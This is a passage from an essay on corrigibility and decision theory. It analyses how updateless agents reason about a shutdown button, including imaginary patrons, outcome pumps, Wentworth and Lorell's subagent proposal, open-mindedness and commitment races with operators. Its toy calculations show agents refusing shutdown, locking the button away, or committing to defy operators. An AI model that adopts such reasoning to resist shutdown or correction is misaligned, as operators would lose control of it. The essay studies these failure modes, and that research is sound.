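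Anyone who wanted the agent to resist shutdown could use the same reasoning. Suppose a third party promises 150 on heads to an agent that would refuse the shutdown on tails. Refusing is then worth 75 in advance, compared with 45 for accepting, so the updateless agent refuses. Any prize above 90 would have the same effect, so the developer's offer works only as long as nobody makes a better one.

The third party doesn't even have to exist. Go back to the off-switch game with a prior of 0.6, where obeying was worth 4.6 and ignoring was worth −2. Suppose that the agent's prior also gives a probability of 0.001 to a world containing a patron. The patron pays 10,000 to any agent that would ignore the button in the ordinary world, where there is no patron. If nothing else of value happens in the patron's world, the policies are worth:

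- Obey a press: 0.999 × 4.6 ≈ 4.6
- Ignore a press: 0.999 × (−2) + 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 8.0

The updateless agent ignores the button even after proving that there is no patron, and even though it expects to lose 15.7 on average by carrying on after a press. An updating agent with the same prior stops considering the patron once it learns there isn't one, and obeys. An updateless agent with a bad prior poses an extra danger because a possibility may keep influencing its policy after evidence has refuted it. Adding a second operator with a second button can't help, because the patron's offer can cover that situation too.

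LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, says that updateless decision theory works well for well-defined problems but "in some senses, does not learn". In a repeated mugging, the developer comes back every week and asks for another shutdown because of the same coin toss, each time with a further 100 at stake on heads. An updateless agent whose prior covers this arrangement accepts every week. After a hundred weeks it has given up 1,000 because of a coin whose result it has known since the first week. This suits the developer, but an agent that had accepted the patron's terms would ignore her just as persistently.

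### Ruling out the press

An agent might also assign zero probability to the button being pressed. A designer could want this, since an agent that is certain no press will come has no reason to jam the button, though the agent may find another use for the button.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate a real mechanism. Suppose that the agent ranks its actions by how well things go on average in the cases where nobody presses the button. Each of its projects has an even chance of succeeding, and it builds a device that presses the button in 90 per cent of failures. Out of every hundred projects, 50 succeed without a press, 45 fail with one, and 5 fail without one. The agent counts only the 55 cases without a press, so it puts its chance of success at 91 per cent instead of 50. If success is worth 10 units of value, the agent would give up as much as 4.1 units to have the device,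 although half its projects still fail. The device also means that the button gets pressed for the agent's reasons rather than the operators'.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the same effect in an agent that treats the chance that the button is pressed as fixed at 25 per cent. If an asteroid is probably going to hit the Earth, this agent can arrange to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It then believes it has cut the chance of an impact to 25 per cent. It could also buy a lottery ticket, arrange to press the button if the ticket loses, and expect a 75 per cent chance of winning. Arbital calls a button used this way an "outcome pump".

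A real press would leave such an agent without guidance from its prior. Bayes' rule is undefined after an event with probability zero, so an updating agent would have to find new beliefs by some other method. An updateless agent would have a policy to follow, but it would have picked that policy from a tie between obeying the press and ignoring it. Carey and Everitt call an agent obedient if it is certain to shut down when someone intervenes to make the human request it, whether or not the request would otherwise have occurred. Operators need this condition rather than the weaker one that the agent never disobeys a request that can occur under its policy. Judged by its own prior, an agent that rules out requests meets the weaker condition whatever it would do after one.

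John Wentworth and David Lorell have proposed a repair that uses Pearl's "do" operator. Their AI contains two subagents, one that pursues the ordinary task and one that pursues a safe shutdown. Before the button's state is settled, the AI acts only if both subagents agree, and otherwise takes a default action. The task subagent chooses as if an intervention from outside the causal order will keep the button unpressed, and the shutdown subagent chooses as if such an intervention will press it.

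This removes the outcome pump. Setting the button to "unpressed" by intervention cuts its link to everything that would normally cause a press, including the agent's device. In the example above, the task subagent would put the chance of success at 50 per cent with or without the device, so it would give up nothing to get it. Each subagent is also willing to bet all its influence on the button being in the state it assumes. The task subagent therefore agrees to hand over control if the button is pressed, in exchange for full control if it isn't. Until then, the shutdown subagent can veto anything that would make a later shutdown worse than the default action would, such as building a helper that cares only about the task.

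The bargain has to hold after the button's state is known, when the losing subagent might want to back out. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents can make binding contracts. Updatelessness might partly replace that assumption, since an updateless task subagent still gives no weight to worlds where the button is pressed, and so, judged from its prior, loses nothing by handing over control in them. Wentworth and Lorell do not claim this themselves.

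Wentworth and Lorell are least confident that the AI will leave the button alone. Readers of the proposal pointed out that the AI would bet against any connection between the button and the person pressing it, and so lose money to anyone who knew better. It would also not care whether people could reach the button. It might lock the button in a vault to get a clear reading of its state, because neither subagent believes that people affect that state. Wentworth and Lorell concede that the design gives the AI no motive to keep the button working or the operators alive.

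Earlier causal proposals face similar doubts. Arbital attributes one to Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, and suggests that their agent would give almost no probability to the actual world, where the button's state is correlated with other things. *stop button towards a causal solution* describes a worse failure. In its example, the operators are desperate to turn the AI off, but it locks the doors and explains that their wish has ordinary causes, whereas it cares only about wishes that arise by miraculous intervention. This objection applies less to Wentworth and Lorell's agent because its subagents settle their bet on the button's actual state, so a press that gets through does hand over control.

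### Possibilities that the prior left out

An agent may also fail to consider a possibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of an agent that is uncertain about the wrong things. Its programmers tell it to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and wants to find out. It still resists being turned off, because shutdown would stop it from drugging people. It never considers that its programmers might have given it the wrong instruction.

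Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses an agent already has. An updating agent that thinks of a new hypothesis therefore has to revise its beliefs in some other way, but it is then free to change its plan. An updateless agent has already settled on a policy, and Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what it should do when it becomes aware of something that would have changed its choice.

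An agent is closed-minded if it discovers a hypothesis that its prior left out but ignores it and keeps to its policy. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had when it chose its policy, had it known of the new hypothesis, and switches to the policy that this prior favours. It can consider only policies that fit what it has already done. If it has jammed the shutdown button, it can't choose never to have jammed it, but it can choose to repair the button.

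In an invented variant of the off-switch game, an agent has only ever conceived of good outcomes. It regards every press of the button as an accident, so it adopts a policy of ignoring the button. Later, it realises that its action could have a harmful side effect, which would make the action worth −20. A closed-minded agent goes on ignoring the button, while an open-minded one asks how likely it should have thought the side effect at the start, and begins to obey if the answer is more than 1 in 19, or about 5.3 per cent.

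Open-minded updatelessness differs from ordinary updating in that the agent doesn't condition its new prior on what it has observed. In the coin-toss version of shutdown, the agent's prior already included both results. Learning that the coin landed tails adds no new hypothesis, so an open-minded agent still accepts the shutdown. It would also still be swayed by the imaginary patron, because it had already considered the patron and assigned a probability of 0.001. This would change only if the agent came to reject the principles it used to set that probability. Macé and colleagues think it plausible that agents should be able to revisit their commitments on such grounds, but leave this out of their model.

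Much therefore depends on how the agent sets its revised prior. It could divide probability equally among the hypotheses it knows of, which would give the side effect a probability of one half, but Macé and colleagues regard this rule as unrealistic. Another proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses unchanged, but it doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get. Critics also object that discovering a new possibility can affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. An agent could thus be fully open-minded and still give the side effect a probability of 1 per cent, and so keep ignoring the button.

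Open-mindedness also lets other people manipulate the agent. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor who knows her policy. He will swerve if her policy is to drive straight no matter what he does, so her best policy is never to swerve. It hasn't occurred to her that he might be crazy and drive straight regardless. When he drives straight, she considers this possibility for the first time. She loses 1 if she swerves and 10 if they crash, so she swerves if she now believes that she should have assigned more than a 10 per cent chance to his being crazy. A sane predictor who foresees this will drive straight to make her consider the possibility and swerve.

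Somebody who wanted an AI to keep running could exploit it in the same way, for example by suggesting that attackers had taken over the operators' controls. If the agent had never considered this possibility, it might conclude that a policy of ignoring presses would have been better. Macé and colleagues also define a version that does not revise its policy when revising it would let someone exploit the agent. They prefer the exploitable version, because the other can leave an agent following a policy that it now thinks was a mistake from the start. They prove that no version can always avoid both faults.

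Macé and colleagues suggest that an open-minded agent could choose to stop being open-minded if reconsidering took too much computation, if it expected to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or if other agents responded better to a fixed policy. Operators would have most to fear from the second motive, because an agent that foresaw being persuaded to accept shutdown, and disliked the prospect, could fix its policy before anyone could show it what its prior had missed.

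### Goals learned from the surroundings

So far, an updateless agent could change its beliefs about its goal as it learned, without changing the standard by which it had chosen its policy. Vladimir Nesov argues that a corrigible agent cannot keep the two separate. The usual theory defines an agent's goal without reference to its surroundings, and updatelessness also isolates the goal from the agent's state of knowledge. But a corrigible agent has to learn its goal from the world, especially from the people in it. Its only built-in aim is to work out that goal and pursue it. Since it can never take in the whole world, it always acts on an approximation.

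An updateless choice makes the approximation worse, because the agent has to choose from an earlier standpoint, when it knew less. The goal it can work out from there may differ from the goals its later versions work out once they know more, and those goals will also differ from one another, depending on what each version learns. Nesov concludes that the early agent is coordinating a coalition of possible successors that want different things, rather than planning for a single later self with settled aims.

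The coin-toss version of shutdown shows how this could undermine a commitment. Suppose the toss also determines what the agent learns about its operators, so that on heads it discovers that they want research and on tails that they want housing. If the agent accepts shutdown on tails, the tails version loses 10 units of housing and the heads version gains 100 units of research. The early agent, which gives equal weight to both aims, still values this policy at 45. But the tails version doesn't care about research, so even if it counts the world where the coin landed heads, it sees only a loss of 10. An updateless agent with a fixed goal would have valued the gain on heads and accepted shutdown.

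The early agent could improve the terms by having the heads version spend 25 of its 100 on housing. Judged from before the toss, and assuming one unit buys as much of either good, the policy would then be worth 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 to the tails version, and the heads version would still be 37.5 better off. Each version would have a reason to keep to the policy if it was willing to count worlds it knew were not real. The figures are invented, but the example fits Nesov's account, in which the agent solves a bargaining problem on behalf of those successors that still listen to it.

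A successor can also stop following the earlier policy, and Nesov suggests that leaving the coalition in this way could be a natural limit on how updateless an agent is. The effect on operators depends on what the departing successor has learned. One that discovers how much they value being able to stop it might abandon an early policy of ignoring the shutdown button, while one that becomes convinced they want the task finished no matter what might abandon a policy of accepting shutdown.

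## An agent that outgrows the self that chose its policy

An agent can also outgrow its early policy just by thinking, even if its goals stay fixed and it observes nothing new. The examples so far have left this out because they assume the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs from the start. A real agent has to work those consequences out, and after years of reasoning it may understand far more than it did when it chose the policy. It then matters whether its earlier choice still binds it.

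### Uncertainty about mathematics

An agent that hasn't computed a distant digit of pi doesn't know whether the digit is odd or even. An agent with unlimited computing power would already know the digit, but it would still have to look at a coin to know how it landed. Uncertainty that more thinking could remove is called logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory can't represent it, because the theory assigns a probability of 1 to every mathematical truth.

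Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a counterlogical mugging, which is counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin. The stakes are again 100 dollars to pay if the digit is odd and 10,000 to gain if it is even. Until the agent computes the digit, it thinks odd and even are equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth 4,950 dollars. The agent then computes the digit and finds it is odd.

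If the agent is updateless about its observations but not about its calculations, it now refuses to pay. It has found that an even digit would contradict arithmetic, so it no longer counts the case in which it would have won. To pay, it needs logical updatelessness, which means choosing a policy from a standpoint that ignores the results of its later reasoning as well as its later observations. The same problem arises if the developer who may ask for a shutdown uses a digit of pi instead of a coin toss. Accepting would still be worth 45 in advance, but only a logically updateless agent would shut down after computing that it had lost.

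Operators are more likely to meet an agent that has concluded through reasoning that it should carry on. Suppose that, in the invented off-switch game with a prior of 0.6, a long calculation would show whether the action is worth 10 or −20. The agent finishes this calculation long after choosing its policy and concludes that the action is good. The operator, who is right 90 per cent of the time, then presses the button.

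A logically updateless agent may still overrule the operator in this case, because its early policy may already have allowed for its later conclusions. Suppose that the agent's calculation approves every good action but also wrongly approves a fraction e of the bad ones, independently of the operator's mistakes. Judged from the start, carrying on after both an approval and a press gains 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.6 compared with stopping, and loses 0.4 × 0.9 × e × 20 = 7.2e. The best early policy is therefore to overrule the operator unless e is above 1/12, or about 8.3 per cent. If the early self believed e was higher than that, it would choose to stop, and a logically updateless agent would then stop however convincing it found its own calculation.

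### Garrabrant's delegation argument

Scott Garrabrant argued in 2017 that being updateless about logic is much harder than being updateless about observations. He pointed out that the agent in the toy models already knows all of logic and learns only from observations, so it begins as capable as it will ever be. We can then treat the agent at the beginning of time as the only agent. It picks a policy, and its later selves follow that policy without thinking.

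If the agent learns logic as it goes, its later selves are smarter than the early one. A full policy would have to specify what to do after every series of thoughts the agent might have, and the early self can't store such a list. If the later selves settle a thousand yes-or-no questions in mathematics, there are 2^1000 possible sets of answers. The early self therefore has to choose a program for its later selves to run, and that program will do thinking that the early self can't follow. Garrabrant concludes that a logically updateless agent has to hand control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand, whereas an agent that is updateless only about observations hands control to a simple policy that it does understand.

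Garrabrant calls this kind of problem robust delegation, in which a limited agent tries to get a more powerful one to do what it wants. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the other, but it has trouble keeping that control. In most applications the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI, and Garrabrant counts corrigibility among the examples. An agent's early self is therefore in roughly the same position toward its later self as operators are toward their AI.

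This suggests that logical updatelessness can't make an agent corrigible, because it would already require a solution to the same problem. Garrabrant doesn't draw that conclusion, and it only partly follows, since two problems can be of the same kind without either depending on the other's solution. An early self also has an advantage over human operators, because it can copy its own goal into its successor, while operators have trouble even stating theirs.

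A commitment to shut down may also be short enough for the early self to write down. The rule "Shut down after a press, whatever you have concluded" covers all 2^1000 sets of answers, and the early self understands it. The later self has to judge only whether a press has occurred. If the early self had a reason to choose this rule, shutdown compliance could therefore survive any amount of later reasoning.

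Non-interference is harder to fix in advance. A later self may discover ways to influence its operators that the early self had no concept of, so a rule against interference has to let the later self decide what counts as interfering. The early self would then rely on a smarter agent to apply the rule as intended, which is the delegation problem again. Wider forms of corrigibility, such as repairing a broken shutdown button, leave even more to the later self. For these, the inference from Garrabrant's argument seems right. Logical updatelessness would preserve them only if someone had already worked out how a weaker mind can direct a stronger one.

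### Choosing a policy at an early stage of thought

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) offers a partial substitute for logical updatelessness. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm devised by Garrabrant and others that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves those probabilities as it runs. The algorithm works like a betting market in which programs buy and sell statements, and the price of a statement is its probability. A program that finds a pattern in the digits of pi can profit until prices reflect the pattern. The algorithm sets prices so that no program within a given limit on computing time can exploit the market forever.

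Demski's agent runs the inductor for n steps before it acts. But it stops at an earlier step, f(n), and uses the beliefs it has by then to compare policies. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs after all n steps and returns an act. The agent chooses

the policy π that maximises E( U | the agent follows π ), using its beliefs at step f(n).

It then runs the inductor to step n and does what π prescribes for the resulting beliefs. Most of the computation happens after the agent has chosen how to act on the results.

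This agent pays in a counterlogical mugging if the digit is too hard for its early stage to compute. Demski also considers a case much like that of developers who deploy only obedient agents. A creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting them is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. The agent plants the flowers if it chose its policy before it could work out from its axioms or sensory data that it exists, but not if it chose later. Similarly, to get deployed, an agent would commit to obeying a shutdown button only if its early stage hadn't yet worked out that it was already deployed.

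Choosing f is difficult. Suppose the inductor's beliefs become sensible after 30 steps and it can compute a certain digit after 100. If f(n) is the square root of n, the early stage has sensible beliefs but cannot yet compute the digit when n is between 900 and 10,000. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, this window runs from about a billion steps to about 10^30. The logarithm makes the window much longer, but the agent has to run for about a billion steps before its policies make sense. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" and offers no rule for choosing f.

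An agent that chooses its policy too early relies on beliefs that are close to arbitrary. It might decide to ignore every press because of a false belief that a few more steps would have corrected. Demski warned in the comments that an AI that chooses too early can give up control to entities that people don't believe exist, as the agent that deferred to an imaginary patron did. An agent that chooses too late already knows the digit, or knows that its developers have deployed it, and so has lost its reason to commit. Another commenter suggested letting an even earlier stage decide how the early stage should choose. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, replied that extra stages protect the agent from learning things too soon but also leave more to a very ignorant chooser.

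The choice of f also determines how long a commitment lasts. Because f(n) keeps growing, the early stage eventually learns whatever it once didn't know. In the square-root illustration, the agent would pay the mugger if it had 9,000 steps to think and refuse if it had 11,000. An operator who relied on such a commitment would need to know when it would lapse. A single policy for a whole series of choices would avoid this, but Demski notes that the agent would then be locked into that policy, which might or might not be clever enough to have the agent consider alternatives.

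Policy selection also seems to fail in a puzzle called Troll Bridge, however slowly f grows. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses only as an experiment, to learn what crossing does. Let P be the statement that crossing leads to an explosion. If the agent could prove P, it would cross only as an experiment, so the troll would blow up the bridge and P would be true. The agent can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove P, so the agent avoids the bridge, even if it began by believing, correctly, that it could cross safely. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and one commenter doubted it. If the proof is sound, further reasoning can lead an agent to abandon a good early policy even when that reasoning contains no logical error.

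### Whether the other digit is a real possibility

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a post based on a discussion with Demski, questions whether an agent should care about mathematically impossible worlds at all. It considers a universal inductor, a logical inductor that starts without any theorems and learns by conditioning on the statements it receives. Suppose the inductor has received a long run of pi's digits, and the mugging concerns a much later digit. The agent gains $2 if the digit has one value, provided it would pay $1 if the digit had the other.

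A sufficiently advanced inductor already gives a high probability to the true digit. If that digit is the one that wins 2 dollars, the agent adopts a policy of paying, since it expects to collect the prize and never have to pay. If it is the losing digit, the agent refuses and keeps its dollar, since the world in which it would have won can't exist.

A predictor might try to prevent this by simulating the agent in a world where the digit is different. But the traders in the inductor compute pi in many ways. Some use encryption, some random sampling, and some check their own work for tampering. To deceive them all, the predictor would have to falsify the rest of mathematics as well. If she falsified only the most obvious calculations, the agent's reward would depend on which methods it happened to use, and the post classes such a problem as unfair. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded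 UDT* instead expects that an agent in the world with an even digit would eventually discover that the digit is even.

The post also argues that an agent gains by learning anything that will be the same in the predictor's simulation as in reality. Suppose a mugging on the same terms depends on a random bit, and the agent can win 2 dollars if the bit is 1 but is asked to pay 1 dollar if it is 0. The agent can first look at a second bit, which matches the first 75 per cent of the time. Paying whatever the second bit shows is worth 0.5 dollars on average. Paying only if the second bit is 1 is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = 0.625 dollars, so the agent should look. This holds only if the predictor leaves the second bit unchanged when she simulates the opposite value of the first.

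Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, make the same point with a coin of unknown bias. The agent watches practice tosses, then faces a counterfactual mugging. On heads, a predictor asks it for 10 dollars. On tails, she gives it 100 dollars if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. If she considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it saw, it should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If she averages over all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

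These doubts matter less in the deployment example. Developers who test an agent need to predict what it will do after a press, once it has done its actual reasoning, and they can do this without imagining false mathematics. Most of the agent's calculations come out the same in an accurate prediction as in reality, so it loses nothing by using them. But it must not treat the developers' own decision as settled.

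### Updating on calculations but not on observations

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, reports that a fully satisfactory form of updatelessness probably doesn't exist. A reader suggested a compromise in which the agent stays updateless about its observations but updates on its own calculations. This agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly and would still cooperate in common problems involving predictors. It would do badly in counterlogical muggings, but the reader expected these to be rare. The agent could also prepare for them in other ways, such as building a second agent that would pay.

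Soto objected that no sharp line separates calculations from observations, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The reader answered that a designer can draw the line by giving the agent a prior over possible worlds and a channel through which it observes them. Anything the agent works out internally then counts as a calculation. This definition seems good enough for a machine with well-defined sensors, but a machine that looks up a digit of pi online learns mathematics by observation. Soto accepted that the philosophical problem may not matter in practice.

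He was more worried about other agents. Even if they all drew the line in the same place, some might refuse to update on calculations to gain an advantage, and an agent that had given up this option could do worse against them. The reader, who was willing to lose some value in exchange for a simpler theory, didn't see why such agents were a problem and asked for a realistic case in which being updateless about logic helps. Soto thought the most likely cases were in bargaining, where each side may rush to commit before thinking.

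Demski discusses a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can calculate exactly what she will conclude. If the agent treats her conclusion as settled, it takes both boxes. She can't follow all its calculations, but she can still learn to expect this, so she leaves the second box empty. Demski's agent does better because its early stage chooses a policy before it can calculate her conclusion.

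In the shutdown case, the developers take the predictor's place. An agent that is more capable than its developers might simulate their deployment test and calculate that it passes. If it updates on this calculation, it ignores the button press, as a CDT agent would. Developers who foresaw this would leave it switched off. This application to shutdown is an inference, but it shows that an agent following the compromise can lose its commitment to obey just when it has become more capable than the people who test it.

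### Early mistakes that never go away

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Cole Wyeth (2025) objects to binding an agent to its early view of mathematics at all. He thinks consistency is a good standard for an agent's beliefs, but that updateless theories take it too far. A prior that captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs. Wyeth expects agents with reasonable priors to eventually agree if they update, but an updateless agent keeps acting on its prior. If it is also logically updateless, it may follow a "stupid strategy forever" because it was once wrong about mathematics.

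Wyeth also asks how far back an agent's commitments should go, and finds that updateless theorists disagree. One answer is to before the agent existed, in case somebody reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. The deployment example requires something like this standpoint. But from there the agent knows only what pure reason can establish about the universe. If its commitments go back only to shortly after its creation, it knows some basic facts, but it also knows that it exists, so it has no reason to obey in order to be created.

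His alternative starts from evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility given that it performs that act. Wyeth would have an agent apply EDT to policies, using everything it currently knows to decide which commitments to make. LessWrong writers call the result "Son of EDT". It does well against predictors it anticipated. Operators could expect it to commit to obeying the button if it understood the developers' test in time, much like the CDT agent that commits before they examine it.

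This agent might start modifying itself too early, when it has just come into existence and knows almost nothing. Wyeth says that a new agent should have the means to modify itself only if someone can safely undo the changes and restart it. He also admits that the agent's eventual policy may be very hard to understand. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a form of EDT that evaluates single acts instead of policies. It uses EDT partly because current machine-learning models estimate the conditional probabilities that EDT needs and don't easily represent causal interventions.

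Demski shares some of Wyeth's concerns. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, he considers a condition called Eventual Learning, under which an agent always acts like an updateless agent whose prior includes everything it had observed up to some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward. Such an agent would eventually stop paying a mugger who came back every week over the same coin flip, and would eventually drop a commitment to shut down if that commitment depended on ignoring something it had learned. Demski doesn't insist on the condition, but uses it to show that updatelessness can conflict with learning.

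Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) describes an agent that has to learn whether people want rainbows or puppies, which are equally likely. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people want rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they want puppies. People care equally about what fills the actual world and what fills the possible world where they would have wanted the other thing. Before the agent learns what people want, the expected value of making rainbows in both worlds is 0.5 × 200 = 100, while that of making whatever people turn out to want is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. An updateless agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies, and by the same reasoning it could disregard their requests to stop.

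Demski's remedy treats the two hypotheses about human values as parties to a bargain. If no bargain is reached, the agent does what an updating agent would do, so neither hypothesis can end up worse off than it would with updating. In this example, the agent would make what people want. One reader objected that if people care equally about both worlds, the agent should make rainbows, since they are easier to make. Demski answered that the probabilities describe people's uncertainty about their true values, and that making rainbows would be a catastrophe if people wanted puppies.

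The remedy gives no guidance when two hypotheses are exact opposites, because no bargain can be an improvement under both. An agent that didn't know whether its operators wanted it to run or to stop could face this problem if running were exactly as good under one hypothesis as it was bad under the other. It would then have no reason to prefer any bargain to simply updating.

### Proofs that an agent trusts its later self

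In their 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues prove some early results about when an agent will leave its later choices alone. They say that one self trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it can. The version of UDT that chooses whole policies trusts itself in this sense if the value of a policy depends only on outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification is then worth exactly as much as one that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

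They find this result unsatisfying because one calculation chooses everything, so the early self never has to trust a later one. A realistic theorem has to allow for an early self that can't predict what its later self will do. They come closer with Dai's first version of UDT, which chooses one response at a time. In this theorem, the agent knows that its later choices will come from the same decision rule, but not what those choices will be. It still has to know how good they will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also assume that each self-modification changes only one response.

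No one has yet finished extending these results to an agent that is uncertain about mathematics. Demski and colleagues call the prior of such an agent "terrible", because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They want the agent to act as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to, but it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They propose treating its whole state of belief as the observation, but a statement listing all the agent's current probabilities is much longer than any statement it has assigned a probability to. An unpublished idea of Sam Eisenstat's addresses this problem, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further conditions would make a version of UDT possible. They describe the logically updateless theory that Soto and Demski produced in 2023 as "not a very good one".

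In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski still defends UDT against theories that always update, but he considers its need for a prior a real drawback. One unresolved question he mentions is which mathematical truths the prior should include.

Even a complete theorem of this kind would cover only the agent's trust in itself. Demski and colleagues treat corrigibility as a separate relation, in which an AI trusts humans enough not to interfere with them, including when they want to shut it down. An agent could fully trust its later selves without trusting its operators at all. If it started with a policy of jamming the shutdown button, its trust in itself would help keep that policy in place.

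## An agent and an operator who each try to commit first

In most of the cases so far, the operator had decided what to do before the agent chose its policy. She pressed the button at a known rate, or she deployed only agents she expected to obey. But an operator can also respond to the agent's policy. If she would rather leave an agent that refuses running than fight it, the agent may gain by committing to refuse before she commits to pressing. Choosing a policy in advance then works against her, because the agent will keep a commitment to refuse as reliably as one to obey.

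### Why agents commit before they have thought

In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself before the other does, which pushes both to commit before thinking. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver visibly throws out his steering wheel, the other has to swerve or crash, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

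Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten someone if it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it is worried enough about its reputation. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control the other.

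Whether an agent commits first depends on how little it knew about the other's commitments when it made its own, not on clock time, because each agent learns about the other at its own pace. This makes thinking before committing risky. In a game of Chicken, a driver who works out that his opponent will never swerve has no good option except to swerve, and an opponent who foresees this has a reason never to swerve. Each driver does better to commit before working out what the other will do, although both would benefit if everyone thought for longer.

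Agents will weigh this pressure against the value of learning more, but Kokotajlo expects the pressure to make them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He describes becoming updateless as making a large number of commitments at once, and thinks agents have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

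In his main example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying when others demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives them, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, these commitments lock them into a war.

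For example, suppose the two systems have to divide ten units of computing power, and the second can use no more than five. The Nash solution gives them five each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 6.7 and the second about 3.3. If the first has committed to fighting for its 6.7 and the second for its five, no division will satisfy both.

Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might carry out devastating threats even though people rarely do. An AI could make a lasting commitment by altering its code, and could prove more easily than a person that it had committed itself. It might also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to protect its reputation. He thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing disaster, though he doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

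### Shutdown as a game of Chicken

Shutdown can have the same structure. In this invented version, the operator decides whether to press the button and the agent decides whether it would comply. The first number in each cell is the operator's payoff and the second is the agent's.

| | Agent complies | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Operator presses | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Operator holds back | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

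If the operator presses and the agent refuses, she has to destroy equipment to stop it, and it loses its work. If she holds back because the agent would refuse, she loses control over it, and it no longer has to keep its work interruptible. Each side wants to stand firm if the other will yield, but otherwise to yield.

Suppose first that the agent's policy has no influence on the operator. If she presses with probability p, complying is worth 2 − p to the agent and refusing is worth 3 − 13p. Refusing is better only if p is below 1/12, so the agent will comply unless it thinks she is very unlikely to press.

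The calculation changes if the operator can learn or predict the agent's policy. Let s be the probability, according to the agent's prior, that an operator facing a committed refuser holds back. A policy of refusing is then worth

3s − 10(1 − s) = 13s − 10.

If the operator always presses when she expects the agent to comply, complying is worth 1. The agent commits to refusing if s is greater than 11/13, or about 0.85.

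With s at 0.9, refusing is worth 1.7, so the updateless agent adopts that policy. Suppose it then meets the one operator in ten who presses anyway. An agent that decided afresh would compare 1 with −10 and shut down. The updateless agent still gives full weight to the nine operators in ten who would have held back, so it refuses and both sides lose 10. Its tendency to stick to its policy, which made it attractive to operators, is dangerous to them in this case.

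The threshold also depends on how the operator treats agents that comply. If she presses the button on a compliant agent with probability t, complying is worth 2 − t, and the agent refuses only if s exceeds (12 − t)/13. An operator who never stopped a compliant agent would raise the threshold to about 0.92. With s at 0.9, the agent complies as long as t is below 0.3. An operator who presses the button only when she has a good reason therefore makes compliance the better policy, provided that the agent expects this restraint when it chooses.

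### What the operator can do

The operator might try to commit first by announcing that she will press whenever she sees fit, whatever the agent has committed to. She can do this early, since she is there before the agent exists. But she can't rewrite her own code, so the agent may doubt that she will follow through. The announcement can also hurt her, because if the agent has already committed to refusing, she will lose 10 by pressing.

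Suppose that the agent does believe her. A CDT agent takes her commitment as settled and complies. An updateless agent asks which operators would have made such a commitment. Say that a fraction u of operators would commit to pressing no matter what they expected of the agent, while the rest would do so only if they predicted that it would give in, and would otherwise hold back. If the agent's policy is to give in to committed operators, they all commit and it gets 1. If its policy is to refuse, it gets

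−10u + 3(1 − u) = 3 − 13u.

Refusing is better if u is below 2/13, or about 15 per cent. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold, because the operators who hold back make up the remaining 1 − u. Committing first therefore helps the operator only if the agent thinks it likely enough that she would have committed anyway.

The operator does better if she has already committed at the point from which the agent judges its policies. If the agent's prior gives a press probability 1, s is zero and refusing is worth −10. But an agent that judged its policies from a time before she committed would again consider whether a policy of refusing could have stopped her from committing. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists this among the problems that UDT has exposed but not solved, because the race extends into logical time (the order in which agents work out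 facts about each other) and the obvious remedy, logical updatelessness, is hard to make work.

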